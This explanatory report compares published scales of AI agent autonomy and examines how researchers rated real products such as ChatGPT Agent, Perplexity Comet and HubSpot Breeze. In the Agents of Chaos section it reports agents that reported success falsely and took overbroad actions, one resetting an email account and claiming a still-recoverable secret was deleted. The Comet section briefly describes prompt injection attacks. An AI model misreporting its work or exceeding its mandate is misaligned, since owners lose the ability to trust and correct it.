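| Level | What the system can do alone | What the principal does |
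|---|---|---|
| A.0 (none) | Nothing | Dictates every action |
| A.1 (restricted) | A single automated task | Oversees all other tasks directly |
| A.2 (partial) | A range of automated tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control at any time |
| A.3 (intermediate) | The majority of tasks | Provides input for critical decisions |
| A.4 (high) | All tasks in certain circumstances | Oversees the system when those circumstances don't hold |
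| A.5 (full) | All tasks | Nothing |

The resemblance to driving is closest at A.2 and A.4, which correspond to Levels 2 and 4 for cars. A.3 differs from Level 3 because the system needs its principal for important decisions in any conditions, whereas a Level 3 driver takes over when the car's stated conditions end. This change makes sense for office software, because a critical decision, such as whether to sign a contract, can come up in ordinary conditions.

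The word "tasks" makes this scale hard to apply. Driving consists of a fairly fixed set of tasks, such as steering, braking and watching the road, so it makes sense to ask whether a car does some or all of them, but a general assistant has no such set. An email classifier that sorts messages by itself could be rated A.1, because it does "a single automated task", or A.5, because sorting is its entire job and so it does "all tasks" without oversight.

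Two raters could agree on every fact about a program and still give it different levels because they define its job differently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, A.3 for autonomy. It chooses its moves without human oversight, but people have to start and end the games, deal with technical problems and make sure that it complies with tournament rules. A.3 is reasonable if the job is taking part in a tournament, but AlphaGo looks more autonomous than that if the job is only playing Go.

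Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition also concerns what a system can do, while Feng and colleagues' concerns what its developer designed it to do. Suppose a company adds an approval gate to an agent that could finish its work without one. The agent's level falls to L4 or lower on Feng and colleagues' scale. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, a rater could argue that the level is unchanged, since the agent can still perform the same tasks, or that the agent belongs at A.3, since it now relies on its principal for critical decisions. The second reading is more useful for rating products because it describes what the user will experience.

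### Knowing when to hand over

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, also starts from the driving levels but gives more weight to the agent's own judgement. The paper is about machines that should sometimes refuse an instruction, as a guide dog refuses to lead its handler into the path of a car. Before considering refusal, Mirsky sets out six levels of autonomy, mostly with examples from robotics:

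- **L0, no autonomy:** A factory arm repeats a fixed sequence of movements, even if the part it should pick up is missing.
- **L1, support:** A grammar checker suggests corrections but changes nothing without the user's approval.
- **L2, occasional autonomy:** A robot vacuum maps and cleans a room, but needs a person's help with new obstacles or to resume after a pause.
- **L3, limited autonomy:** A surgical robot stitches a wound and calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding.
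- **L4, full autonomy under constraints:** A warehouse robot manages stock within a fenced site, where supervisors can override it.
- **L5, full autonomy:** A digital agronomist runs a farm from planting to harvest and revises its long-term strategy without human oversight.

The distinctive step on Mirsky's scale is from L2 to L3, where the agent becomes able to decide for itself when to transfer control back to a person. The vacuum needs help because it can't continue. The surgical robot could perhaps go on stitching, but it detects that the situation has moved outside its competence and calls someone who can deal with it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, by contrast, the user can start the transfer of control that distinguishes L2 from L3.

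Mirsky's L3 requires an agent to notice its own limits, which makes competence part of the level. An agent that fails to do this doesn't qualify, however much freedom its owner gives it. Feng and colleagues want an L3 agent to consult its user at the right moments, but they treat bad timing as a design problem, so an agent that asks useless questions is still L3, though a poor one.

The lower levels are harder to apply to software. Mirsky describes the autonomy of modern grammar checkers as L1, while noting that they often correct errors without asking. Mirsky also associates L1 with Electric Elves, an older research system that could reschedule meetings without explicit approval when its users were unavailable. Under the working definitions, a program that reschedules a meeting by itself is at the run level for that task.

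### Wide permissions at Mirsky's L2

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) applied Mirsky's scale to agents with few restrictions. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to tools, long-term memory and messaging services. Each agent had its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from the researchers' personal files. The agents had email accounts and a chat service. They could run any command through the machine's shell, a text interface for controlling a computer, and could edit their own operating instructions. Over two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

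The agents sent emails, ran shell commands and managed files themselves. Shapira and colleagues, who include Mirsky, still placed them at Mirsky's L2. They argued that the agents could do well-defined parts of a job alone but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when they should defer to their owners.

Several incidents support this. In one case, agents responded to brief conversational requests by starting background processes with no stopping condition, then reported success. In another, an agent reset its email account to delete a secret and said the secret was gone, although the data was still recoverable. An agent that understood its limits would have told its owner that it had no tool for deleting a single email.

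Other observations make the placement less certain. The agents answered routine emails themselves but passed unusual or suspicious ones to their owners, which looks like the handover that Mirsky's L3 requires. They also tended to ask for detailed instructions, even when their owners had told them to act autonomously. Shapira and colleagues say that getting stuck and waiting isn't enough for L3, because the agent must monitor its own limits and hand over when appropriate. Many of the requests for instructions therefore don't qualify, but passing on the suspicious emails might.

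The placement therefore depends on the word "reliably", which Shapira and colleagues use but Mirsky's definition of the level does not. Neither source gives a threshold for it. An agent that hands over correctly nine times out of ten might be reliable enough for a mailroom but not for an operating theatre. The study's failures were serious enough to make Mirsky's L2 a reasonable overall rating, but a rater who looked only at email could defend L3.

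Shapira and colleagues also write that the agents took actions appropriate to Mirsky's L4 but had an L2 level of understanding. The label "L2" covers only their understanding, so a manager who took it to mean that the agents worked closely with a user would badly underestimate what they could do unsupervised. Under the working definitions, replying to routine emails without approval counts as "run", whether or not the agent understands its limits. Much of the agents' other work was closer to "walk", because people started most of the actions and gave most of the direction.

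*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes a large enterprise's framework that avoids this problem by using two ratings. Reviewers assess an agent's capability on one five-level scale and set its permitted autonomy on another. The capability rating informs the permitted level but does not determine it, so a highly capable agent can still have tight limits. The OpenClaw agents would be the reverse case, since they had more permission than their capability justified, and two ratings would make the mismatch obvious.

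### From the published levels to crawl, walk and run

A scale from the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) comes closer to the three steps. As Lassiter and Bent summarise it, its four levels describe who decides whether an action goes ahead. At the lowest level, the system recommends an action and a person decides whether to take it. At the second, the system acts only if a person approves. At the third, it acts unless a person stops it, and at the highest, it acts with no human involvement. The customer service bot that sends its reply after 30 seconds unless someone objects would be at the third level.

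The table below applies the working definitions to each scale. The matches are an interpretation, because the scales do not define their levels in terms of crawl, walk and run.

| Scale | Crawl | Walk | Run | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | L1 | L2, L3 and L4 with approval of consequential actions | L4 if the task needs no approval, and L5 | An L1 agent can carry out an action on command, which is walk |
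| Mitchell and colleagues | Often a simple processor | Often a tool call or multi-step agent | Often a multi-step or fully autonomous agent | The user's approval doesn't affect the level, and a simple processor can be at run |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.0 and A.1 | A.2 and A.3 | A.4 and A.5 | A chatbot that only talks can be A.2, and a classifier that works alone can be A.1 |
| Mirsky | L1 | L2 and L3 | L4 and L5 | An agent with wide permissions can stay at Mirsky's L2 because it doesn't know its limits |
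| OECD | Recommends only | Acts if a person approves | Acts unless stopped, or with no human involvement | A user who steers the work without approving each action has no clear level |

The OECD levels match the working definitions best because both describe whether an action needs a person's permission. Mitchell and colleagues' levels match worst because a rater who knows that a product is a multi-step agent still knows very little about whether it is at walk or run, and would have to find out separately whether anyone approves its actions.

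Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale does not separate crawl from walk near the bottom, because level A.2 covers both. They put the 2022 version of ChatGPT at A.2 because it generated answers independently but needed people to start tasks and verify the results. It was at crawl because it could not act outside the chat. A.2 also fits a product that operates a browser while its user watches, ready to intervene, which is at walk.

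L4 is the most awkward of Feng and colleagues' levels to convert, because it can count as either walk or run. Suppose a traveller tells a booking product to ask before spending more than $900. The product stops for approval if the fare is $1,000, which is walk, but completes the purchase alone if the fare is $700, which is run. The product and its settings are the same in both cases, so a rater who converts L4 into a single step also has to say which task the rating covers.

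A scale with three levels doesn't necessarily match crawl, walk, run either. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) proposes three levels for medical agents. The first, "assisted autonomy", is mostly crawl: software might fill in a report template, and a clinician confirms every decision. At the second, "cooperative autonomy", the agent divides up a task, uses specialised tools and presents its results, and a clinician reviews them before any clinical action. One example is a group of agents that work out possible diagnoses and flag critical findings.

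Although the agent does more of the work at the second level than at the first, the product is still at crawl if the agent only presents a diagnosis and the clinician orders the tests and prescribes the treatment. It would reach walk if the agent placed the order itself once the clinician had approved it.

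## Can one number say how agentic a product is?

Most published scales give each product one level. This makes ratings easy to quote, but products that share a level can differ in what they can change, how well they work and what they do without user approval.

### The appeal of a single level

A buyer can easily remember that one product is at L3 and another at L4. Porter, Calinescu and colleagues argue in *INSYTE* that single-level scales no longer suit modern AI systems, but grant that such scales have long helped people in different professions compare systems and plan what to automate. In a large organisation, engineers, lawyers and risk managers all review software. *Separating Capability from Permission*, from the oil company ExxonMobil, limits its scale of permitted autonomy to five levels partly for their sake. The levels have nicknames that run from "hands on" to "mind off".

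Rules can also refer to a level. Porter and colleagues report that some US states have used the driving levels in legislation. However, a British minister told Parliament that the levels were too imprecise for technical standards. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates". A developer would submit a working agent with evidence of how it behaves, and an outside body would test it and certify the highest level at which it may operate. Testers could concentrate on long-term planning in L4 and L5 agents, and on how L2 and L3 agents decide when to ask for feedback. Certificates would also help developers who combine agents. In a team of only L1 agents, every agent would wait for instructions, while L5 agents might communicate so little that people would find the team hard to steer.

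Even the number on a certificate applies only to one model with particular prompts and tools, in one environment. If the developer adds a tool that edits a database, or moves the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, the agent needs a new certificate.

Levels can also exaggerate differences in risk. Feng and colleagues compare an L5 agent that earns money by itself with an L4 agent that can earn it once a user clicks to approve. A safety rule that applies only to agents that succeed unaided would miss the L4 agent, although a single careless click makes the two about equally risky.

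### Agency and autonomy as separate axes

Feng and colleagues describe a calculator agent that runs unsupervised but can only calculate, and another agent that has many tools but keeps stopping for feedback. To say which is more agentic, a rater has to decide how much agency makes up for a lack of autonomy, and neither definition includes a way to decide that.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* avoids the problem by giving autonomy and agency separate five-level scales. The autonomy levels follow Feng and colleagues, and the agency levels describe what the agent can reach.

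| Agency level | What the agent can reach | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the text that a person supplies | Summarising a document |
| 2 | Local tools, with no access to outside systems | Flagging missing fields in a draft form |
| 3 | Outside sources, but only to read them | Searching a case-law database |
| 4 | Outside records, with changes that are cheap to undo | Creating a case note that an official can still amend |
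| 5 | Outside records, with changes that are costly to undo | Submitting a final application |

The calculator agent would be at agency level 2 and autonomy L5. The paper's "Supertool" is nearly the opposite, because it can update official records and send formal notices, but only when a person triggers each step. The paper's "Autonomous Monitor" continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard, but cannot change official records.

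Counting tools is a poor way to measure agency, because a tool adds agency only if it lets the agent achieve something new in its task. A second search engine adds no agency if the agent could already find the same documents.

Agency and autonomy are separate axes, but a developer can't sensibly choose a level of one without considering the other. People have fewer chances to correct the mistakes of a highly autonomous agent, so *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* recommends limiting its agency to what it can handle reliably. Developers who follow this advice give up some agency to gain autonomy, or the reverse. A number that combines the two would therefore tend to be similar for a Supertool and an Autonomous Monitor, although only the Supertool can change an official record and only the monitor works unprompted.

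### Profiles with several dimensions

Engineers separated such ratings long before AI agents existed. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work of an automated system into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying out the action. Within one system, each function can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. The model was meant to help designers decide what to automate, based mainly on the effect on the people who work with the system, because automation changes their work and can give them new things to coordinate.

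The travel products differ only in the last two functions, which the traveller performs at crawl and the product performs at run. The four functions also explain why research mode seemed to fit both crawl and run. It acquires and analyses information almost entirely by itself, but leaves any decision or action to the person who reads the report.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe each system with a profile on four dimensions. Autonomy runs from A.0 to A.5. Efficacy, from E.0 to E.5, combines how much the system can change its environment with how much that environment matters to people. A system with limited influence rates E.1 in a simulation, E.2 if it works through people and E.3 in the physical world. Each step up in influence adds one to the rating. Goal complexity runs from GC.0, for no goal, to GC.5, for a system that can generate its own goals. Generality runs from G.0 to G.5, which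 covers every human cognitive task.

| Dimension | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Efficacy | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.3 | GC.4 | GC.4 |
| Generality | G.1 | G.3 | G.3 | G.2 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel used these older systems as illustrations, so the ratings don't apply to current products. ChatGPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024.

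AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy rating but differ on the other ratings. AlphaGo pursues a single goal on a simulated board, whereas Claude could pursue several goals at once and operate a web browser. The Waymo car can only drive, but it has the highest efficacy because it acts directly on the physical world, where its effects are hard to reverse.

Some pairs of these systems can be ranked without a formula because one system is at least as high as the other on every dimension and higher on at least one. Claude ranks above AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 this way, and the car ranks above AlphaGo. The other three of the six pairs have no such order. For example, the car is ahead of Claude on autonomy and efficacy but behind on generality, so which is "more agentic" depends on how much weight a rater gives each dimension.

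Four ratings can still leave out important facts. E.3 covers both complete control of a simulation and limited control of physical objects. Claude's profile doesn't show whether it asks before submitting a form. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also point out that a profile can change significantly when developers alter the system or deploy it differently.

Porter and colleagues score a system on eight dimensions, each from 0 to 5. Two concern its design, namely how loosely its developers specified its behaviour and how well it adapts. Two cover the breadth and depth of what it does, and two cover the diversity and dynamism of its environment. The last two, intervention and oversight, cover how independent it is from people. Scoring intervention and oversight separately is useful because a user may rarely have to intervene in a product's work but still have to watch it constantly.

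Much of their evidence against single levels comes from transport. The car industry has resorted to labels such as "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" because the rules for Level 3 are uncertain. A Level 3 car needs a human who can take over, but on one maritime scale a Level 3 ship does not. People can also mistake a low level for low risk, even when the system works in an unpredictable environment.

Eight dimensions with six levels each would capture more of these differences, but they allow about 1.7 million combinations (6⁸). Porter and colleagues plot each system's combination on a radar chart, which is good for comparing two systems in detail but can't be quoted in a sentence.

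### What a product can do and what it may do

A profile of a system's abilities can also mislead if the system's owner doesn't let it use them all. *Separating Capability from Permission*, a July 2026 paper by ExxonMobil staff, therefore rates capability (C1 to C5) and allowed autonomy (A1 to A5) separately. Similarly, an employee may be able to do a task alone but still need approval first.

ExxonMobil's reviewers first rate a system's capability, which caps the autonomy they can allow. For example, a C3 system can have at most A3 autonomy. The reviewers then assess the risk and lower the allowed autonomy level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still too high at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

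One of the company's own systems looks for gaps in drilling data, identifies their causes and runs jobs to repair them. Its component agents are each C3, but together they can pursue a goal as broad as "find and fix data gaps", so the whole system is C4. ExxonMobil runs it at A3, where a person approves consequential actions, because a bad repair job could corrupt other data. Another system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil field reports a year. It is C3 but runs at A2, where it only gives advice, because equipment of the wrong size is very hard to replace once it is down a well.

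Under the working definitions, the data system is at walk and the engineering system is at crawl. Their capability ratings alone would suggest that both are more independent than they are. The ratings are still useful because they show that the company could give the data system more freedom without first making it more capable.

The cap on autonomy doesn't suit simple automation. Pattern-recognition models are C1, so ExxonMobil's table caps them at A1, where they act only when a person calls on them. But an email classifier of this kind can sort thousands of messages unprompted. Elsewhere, the paper allows a less capable system more freedom if its scope is tightly limited. That rule fits the classifier better than the table does.

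A3 also covers both agents that get approval before every change and agents that act without approval if people can reverse the result. The first kind is at walk, although the second could be at run.

### One agent or many

Programmers can now run many agents at once, but most scales rate only one agent. Osmani discusses a ladder by the programmer Steve Yegge that runs from using no AI to building one's own system for coordinating agents, but objects that a single ladder mixes up how much autonomy a user gives one agent with how well the user coordinates many. Osmani puts the two on separate axes.

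Osmani calls the first axis "agency", although it is closer to what Feng and colleagues call autonomy. At the low end, an agent suggests actions and waits. In the middle, it works on a limited task and keeps reporting back. At the high end, it pursues a goal by trying different approaches. The second axis, orchestration, starts with one agent. In the middle, several agents work in isolation. At the high end, a coordinating system keeps agents working through a list of jobs and involves a person only when something fails.

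Suppose one programmer has ten agents that each ask before every edit, and another has a single agent that works all night to make a web page load in under a second. The first setup is further along the orchestration axis, and the second is further along the agency axis. But Osmani also combines the axes into one scale of six levels, in which goal-driven work is Level 3 and parallel agents are Level 4. On that scale, the ten agents would rank above the single agent, even though the single agent does far more without asking.

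The orchestration axis partly measures the user's skill. Osmani warns of "fleet cosplay", in which dozens of agents run in parallel while a person manages every dependency between them by hand. A product rating is therefore more useful if it records whether the product or the user coordinates the agents, rather than how many agents there are.

### Scores that add everything up

Another approach is to rate several dimensions and add the results. Agentic.ai, a public directory of AI tools, describes such a score in *How Agenticness Works*. Each tool gets 0 to 4 points on each of eight dimensions, for a maximum of 32, and the total determines which of six levels it reaches. Tools with 12 to 17 points are at Level 2, which means they carry out plans with the user's approval. Tools with 18 to 23 points are at Level 3, which means they handle work in their field independently.

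The directory presents the total as a measure of independence, not quality, but only one of the eight dimensions is autonomy, and another, reliability, is clearly a matter of quality. A tool with 17 points could reach Level 3 by producing more consistent results, and its description would change from working with approval to working independently.

A tool with no points for action or autonomy could still get 24 points from the other six dimensions, enough for Level 4, "Autonomous Operator". A real chatbot is unlikely to score that high, but 2 points each for memory, reliability and safety would put it at Level 1. The directory puts chatbots that only answer questions at Level 0, so it must either give them very few points on every dimension or assign them a level that doesn't match their total.

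Two hypothetical products handle refund requests for a hotel. Product A looks up the booking, proposes a refund and waits for a member of staff to approve it. Product B sends refunds by itself and gives the manager a list of them at the end of the day.

| Dimension | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Action capability | 3 | 3 |
| Autonomy | 1 | 4 |
| Planning and reasoning | 2 | 3 |
| Adaptation and recovery | 1 | 3 |
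| State and continuity (memory) | 3 | 2 |
| Reliability | 3 | 2 |
| Interoperability | 3 | 2 |
| Safety and observability | 4 | 1 |
| **Total** | **20** | **20** |

Both products are at Level 3. Suppose that late on a Sunday a guest wrongly claims that the hotel charged a $600 bill twice. Product A leaves a proposal for the staff, who can check the payment records on Monday. Product B may send the guest $600 before anyone at the hotel has read the message.

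The directory would probably attach a warning to Product B, because it flags tools that can take powerful actions but have weak safety controls. The flag helps because it is based directly on those two dimensions, regardless of the total.

If the hotel switched off Product A's approval step, the product would move from walk to run, but its total might stay at 20. Autonomy could rise from 1 to 3 while safety fell from 4 to 2, because the directory gives safety points for human oversight. A total of 20 can come from 23,940 combinations of ratings on the eight dimensions.

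The directory has since moved to nine dimensions and a maximum of 36 points, according to Drio's registry listing *Agentic.ai Directory MCP server*. In Uncaged Minds' *What is Agenticness, anyway?*, the directory's owner explains that the new dimension, "operator sovereignty", covers how much control users have over a tool, including whether it is open source and whether they can run it themselves. The owner added it because Cline, an open-source coding agent, got the most clicks of the directory's 18 coding agents but ranked only fourth. After the revision, which also changed the criteria for two other dimensions, Cline tied for first place with 19 points.

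Cline scores 19 points in total, including 3 for sovereignty, the new dimension. Cursor scores 18, including 1 for sovereignty. Without that dimension, Cursor would lead by 17 to 16. Being open source doesn't make a tool do more without being asked, so the revision made the score a worse measure of independence, even though it now better matches what visitors like. Clicks are also a poor check on an agenticness score, because the most popular tool need not be the most autonomous.

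The real scores also contain ties like the one between the hotel products. OpenHands, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Factory's Droid all scored 18 points. To get 3 points for adaptation, a tool must notice a failure and try a meaningfully different approach without the user's help. Uncaged Minds found documentation of this for every tool in the tie except OpenHands, which made up the points on other criteria. Devin also met the adaptation standard but scored only 14 points in total, which the owner considers a mistake.

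A total can still help put a long list of tools in rough order, especially if readers can see the separate ratings, as they can in this directory. It works badly when the reader needs a particular property, because points for other properties can make up for its absence. The AI Agent Index avoids this by requiring products to meet all four of its agency criteria, so good planning can't compensate for a lack of write access.

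### What to quote with the level

A single level is safe to quote alongside a short profile that prevents the most serious misunderstandings. The profile should name the scale, because "Level 3" means something different on almost every scale. It should give the task, mode and date, because a new setting or tool can change the level. To cover agency, it should state what the product can change and whether people can undo the result. It should also state what the product does without asking and where it must stop for approval.

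Capability can be rated separately, as it is at ExxonMobil. Osmani recommends writing a longer contract before each run of an agent, which also covers the budget, the evidence of success and whom the agent should contact if it needs help. Someone in charge of an agent needs those details, but a reader doesn't need them to understand what the product is allowed to do alone.

Product A's profile could read, "This product is at the walk level of the crawl, walk, run scale for refund requests in the standard mode, as of June 2026. It can send refunds, which are hard to recover. Staff must approve each one." Product B's profile would replace "walk level" with "run level" and end with "It sends refunds of any size without approval."

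## What levels have researchers given to real products?

The two hotel products are invented. The main published attempt to give levels to real products is the 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues released in February 2026. They rated 30 products on Feng and colleagues' scale, which runs from L1 (the user operates) to L5 (the user only observes). Many entries include a short reason for the rating, which readers can compare with the level's definition.

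### How the researchers rated 30 products

Staufer and colleagues first asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, each in research mode, for the most significant agents available. They compared the results with other directories and asked two experts on the Chinese market to look for gaps. Thirty products met the admission criteria: 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms, on which businesses build agents for their own workflows.

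Each product has 45 fields of information, including its price, its tools, the legal name of its developer and its autonomy level. Seven of the paper's authors filled in the fields, each handling certain categories for all the products. This probably made the autonomy ratings more consistent, but it also means that they depend on how a very small number of people interpreted the scale. One of the seven was Kevin Feng, the first author of the scale.

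The annotators worked from public information and demos. They did not, for example, give every product the same task and count how often it asked for permission. For open-source agents, they read the documentation but not the code.

A second annotator reviewed each of the 1,350 fields. Reviewers found discrepancies in 37 of them, just under 3%, which the annotators settled by discussion. This low rate is weak evidence that the annotators agreed on autonomy levels, because only 30 fields hold one and many of the others hold simple facts, such as a product's name or website. The 37 discrepancies could include all 30 autonomy levels. People are also more likely to accept a rating they are checking than to arrive at the same one independently.

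The researchers then had an AI model, GPT-5.2, search the web for errors in the annotations, and a person checked what it found. In December 2025 they sent the drafts to the companies and gave them four weeks to reply. Only 23% responded, and the researchers received substantive comments on four of the 30 products. So for most products, the developer has neither confirmed nor disputed the level.

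### Levels by type of product

Staufer and colleagues summarise the levels by type of product.

| Type of product | Level | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | L1 to L3 | Carries out one set of actions, then waits for the user's next message |
| Browser | L4 to L5 | Works through a task with few chances for the user to step in |
| Enterprise, during setup | L1 to L2 | Helps an employee choose triggers, actions and limits |
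| Enterprise, once deployed | L3 to L5 | Often starts when an email arrives or a database changes |

In the enterprise rows, the lower range describes the help an AI assistant gives to the employee building the agent. Eight of the 13 platforms have such an assistant. The higher range describes the finished agent, so it is the one a reader needs to know what the agent will do unsupervised. On six platforms, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and IBM watsonx, the finished agent can respond to events without any human involvement.

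Individual products can fall outside these ranges. ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code count as chat products, but both have ratings up to L4. The AI Agent Index rates Opera Neon, a browser agent, at L3, which is below the range for its type. Opera Neon asks its user to approve a plan before it starts, and at some steps it waits for the user to click a play button. L3 fits this well, because an L4 agent wouldn't wait for comments on its plan.

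The evidence for the browser range is also fairly thin. Staufer and colleagues report that users of two of the five browser agents cannot easily intervene during a task, citing Comet and Browser Use as examples. But the AI Agent Index website lists Browser Use as an enterprise product, so of the two, only Comet is in its browser category.

### ChatGPT Agent: L2 to L4

Staufer and colleagues describe one product of each type in detail. Their chat example is ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025 to handle tasks such as booking appointments and making slideshows. It worked on a virtual computer hosted by OpenAI, with a browser and a terminal that had limited network access. Users could follow its work by reading a log of its reasoning and actions or by viewing its desktop.

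The AI Agent Index's entry for ChatGPT Agent gives a separate reason for each level. The user can take over the work and hand it back, and the agent can pass control to the user, which is typical of L2. The agent can also ask for feedback, as at L3. It can sometimes continue if the user doesn't answer, which the annotator counted as L4. Some actions, such as checking out a shopping cart, need the user's input, and sensitive tasks have a "watch mode" in which the user must supervise.

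The user doesn't select one of these three levels as a setting and can take over at any time, so a single booking could show features of all three. The definitions don't make clear which feature should count. The working definitions are easier to apply to a purchase. The agent fills the cart and stops at checkout, so it is at walk.

Staufer and colleagues worry that users may not realise when a request will have consequences outside the chat, because the same interface both answers questions and operates websites. ChatGPT as a whole has an even wider range, covering every level on the scale. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT* puts the ordinary chatbot at L1 to L2, because its tasks are usually narrow and it always returns to the user for further instructions. Staufer and colleagues put deep research at L3 to L5.

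OpenAI published more safety information about ChatGPT Agent than most developers did about their agents. Its system card, a report on a product's risks and tests, covers the agent itself as well as the underlying model, and includes tests of hallucinations, cyber capabilities and attempts to get around the safeguards. ChatGPT Agent was also the only product in the Index that cryptographically signed its web requests, so that websites could verify where they came from. The agent's level depends only on the user's role, so none of this affects it.

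### Perplexity Comet: L4 to L5

Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent, released in July 2025 by the AI search company Perplexity. The company advertises it for jobs from managing an inbox to ordering groceries. While the agent works, the browser tints the window and lists the agent's actions in a sidebar.

Staufer and colleagues describe Comet's autonomy as the highest in the AI Agent Index. They write that Comet proceeds autonomously once the user has started it, whereas ChatGPT Agent has approval gates for sensitive steps. The annotators' note in the Index's *Comet* is more tentative. They report that the user has hardly any opportunity to take over or give feedback, but leave open whether Comet is L4 or L5 because they "haven't run into scenarios where it asks for user approval".

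That observation fits a product that never asks for approval, but it also fits one that asks only in situations the annotators didn't encounter, perhaps a large payment. The Index lists Comet's approval requirements as "Not applicable", which it uses for fields that are irrelevant to a product. But this field is relevant, because whether Comet ever asks for approval would determine whether it is L4 or L5. "UNSURE", which the annotation guide also allowed, would have been more accurate.

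Secondhand reports can easily omit the uncertainty about Comet's level. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes Comet as "one of the most autonomous browser-based AI agents in the Index". This description is fair at either level, and safer than "the highest" because Browser Use has a definite L5 rating.

Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Comet as an agent and no testing by outside organisations. In 2025, security researchers showed that Comet could treat malicious text on a web page as commands, an attack called prompt injection. Other researchers used specially made links to extract data from services connected to the browser. Such attacks are harder to stop in progress when the user has fewer chances to intervene.

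Comet has also caused disputes with website owners. Perplexity argues that an agent fetching a page for its user is like a human assistant, and so need not follow robots.txt, the file where a site states which automated visitors it accepts. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. The L1 to L5 scale doesn't cover these disputes because it describes only the agent's relationship with its user.

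### HubSpot Breeze: L1 to L3, then L5

HubSpot sells software for managing customer relationships. Businesses can create Breeze agents for routine tasks by filling in a template, without writing code. Staufer and colleagues rate Breeze L1 to L3 during this setup, slightly above their general range for enterprise platforms. They rate the finished agent L5 when an event, such as a change in the data, triggers it.

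By default, Breeze agents need approval for their actions. The person who creates an agent can change this, and agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. The L5 rating describes what a business can set up rather than the default, because the researchers rate the most capable agent that a customer could readily configure. Under the working definitions, Breeze is at walk with the default approvals and at run when an event triggers it and it acts without approval.

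Breeze agents mostly work with a company's internal databases and tools, which limits their effect on the outside world. A Breeze agent at L5 could easily do less harm than a browser agent at L4 that buys things on the open web.

Neither HubSpot nor its customer fully controls the finished agent, because HubSpot can't anticipate every use and the customer can't inspect the underlying model. HubSpot has compliance certifications and has had a security firm try to break into the system, but it has not published the methods or results of that test. The business that sets up an agent has most of the responsibility for limiting it.

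### Does L5 allow a pause button?

Feng and colleagues define L5 as the level at which the user can only read the activity log and switch the agent off. Staufer and colleagues shortened this for their annotators to "no means for user involvement". Few of the L5 ratings fit either wording exactly.

| Product | Approval before actions | Way to stop it | Fit with L5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | None | The user can pause or stop it at any time | Good, if pausing doesn't let the user redirect it |
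| Comet | None observed | The user can pause or stop it at any time | Uncertain, because it may sometimes ask for approval |
| Breeze, triggered automatically | Not needed if the business sets it up that way | None documented | Good, if there is an off-switch |

The AI Agent Index rates Browser Use, a browser automation tool, at L5 because its annotators saw no way for a user to interact with the tool beyond assigning the task. But the index's entry also records that the user can pause it.

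A pause button could be little more than a temporary off-switch if the agent resumes the same work afterwards. But if the user can give the agent new instructions before it continues, the user is steering it, and Feng and colleagues describe this kind of pause at L3. A pause button doesn't rule out L5, but a rater has to find out what the user can do while the agent is paused.

Approval gates rule out L5, because approving or refusing an action is a form of input. Staufer and colleagues report that four agents stop only for high-risk steps such as payments and logging in. Such an agent is L4 at most while those gates are active, even if it does everything else alone. If its owner can switch the gates off, it may reach L5 when they are off.

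Breeze may give its users too little control to qualify for L5, which requires an off-switch. Staufer and colleagues list it among four products for which they found no documented way to stop the agent. It may still have an undocumented one, and a business could presumably disable the whole workflow. On some enterprise platforms, the only option is to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment, which is crude but close to what Feng and colleagues mean by an off-switch.

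Staufer and colleagues seem to use L5 for agents that finish a task without asking anything and that users can't easily steer. This category is sensible, but somewhat wider than the L5 that Feng and colleagues defined. All agents in it are at the run level under the working definitions.

### What the ranges mean

Staufer and colleagues note that most agents operate across a range of levels. But the ranges in the entries don't all have the same cause.

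| Product | Range | Why there is a range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | L1 to L4 | It has several modes |
| ChatGPT Agent | L2 to L4 | It has features of several levels at once |
| Comet | L4 to L5 | The annotators couldn't tell which level applied |
| Breeze | L1 to L3, and L5 | The ratings cover setup and the finished agent separately |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the clearest range of levels. In plan mode it works much like a chatbot. By default it needs permission to edit files or run commands. With automatic approval turned on, it can take many steps with different tools without asking. Anyone with access can check both ends of the range by switching modes.

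Comet's range means only that the researchers rated it L4 or higher, not that it ever operates at L5. Someone who read it like Claude Code's range would conclude that Comet sometimes asks for approval and sometimes doesn't, which nobody had observed.

Wide ranges are also hard to prove wrong. A rating of L1 to L4 excludes only L5, so two reviewers could accept it while disagreeing about how the product usually behaves. This is another reason not to give much weight to the small number of discrepancies. A separate level for each mode, with any uncertainty stated explicitly, would be easier to check.

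### The example products from June 2025

When Feng and colleagues published their scale, they had already assigned levels to 14 systems based on public releases and demos as of June 2025.

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| L1 (operator) | ChatGPT Canvas, Microsoft Copilot, IdeaSynth |
| L2 (collaborator) | OpenAI Operator, Cocoa, Co-Gym |
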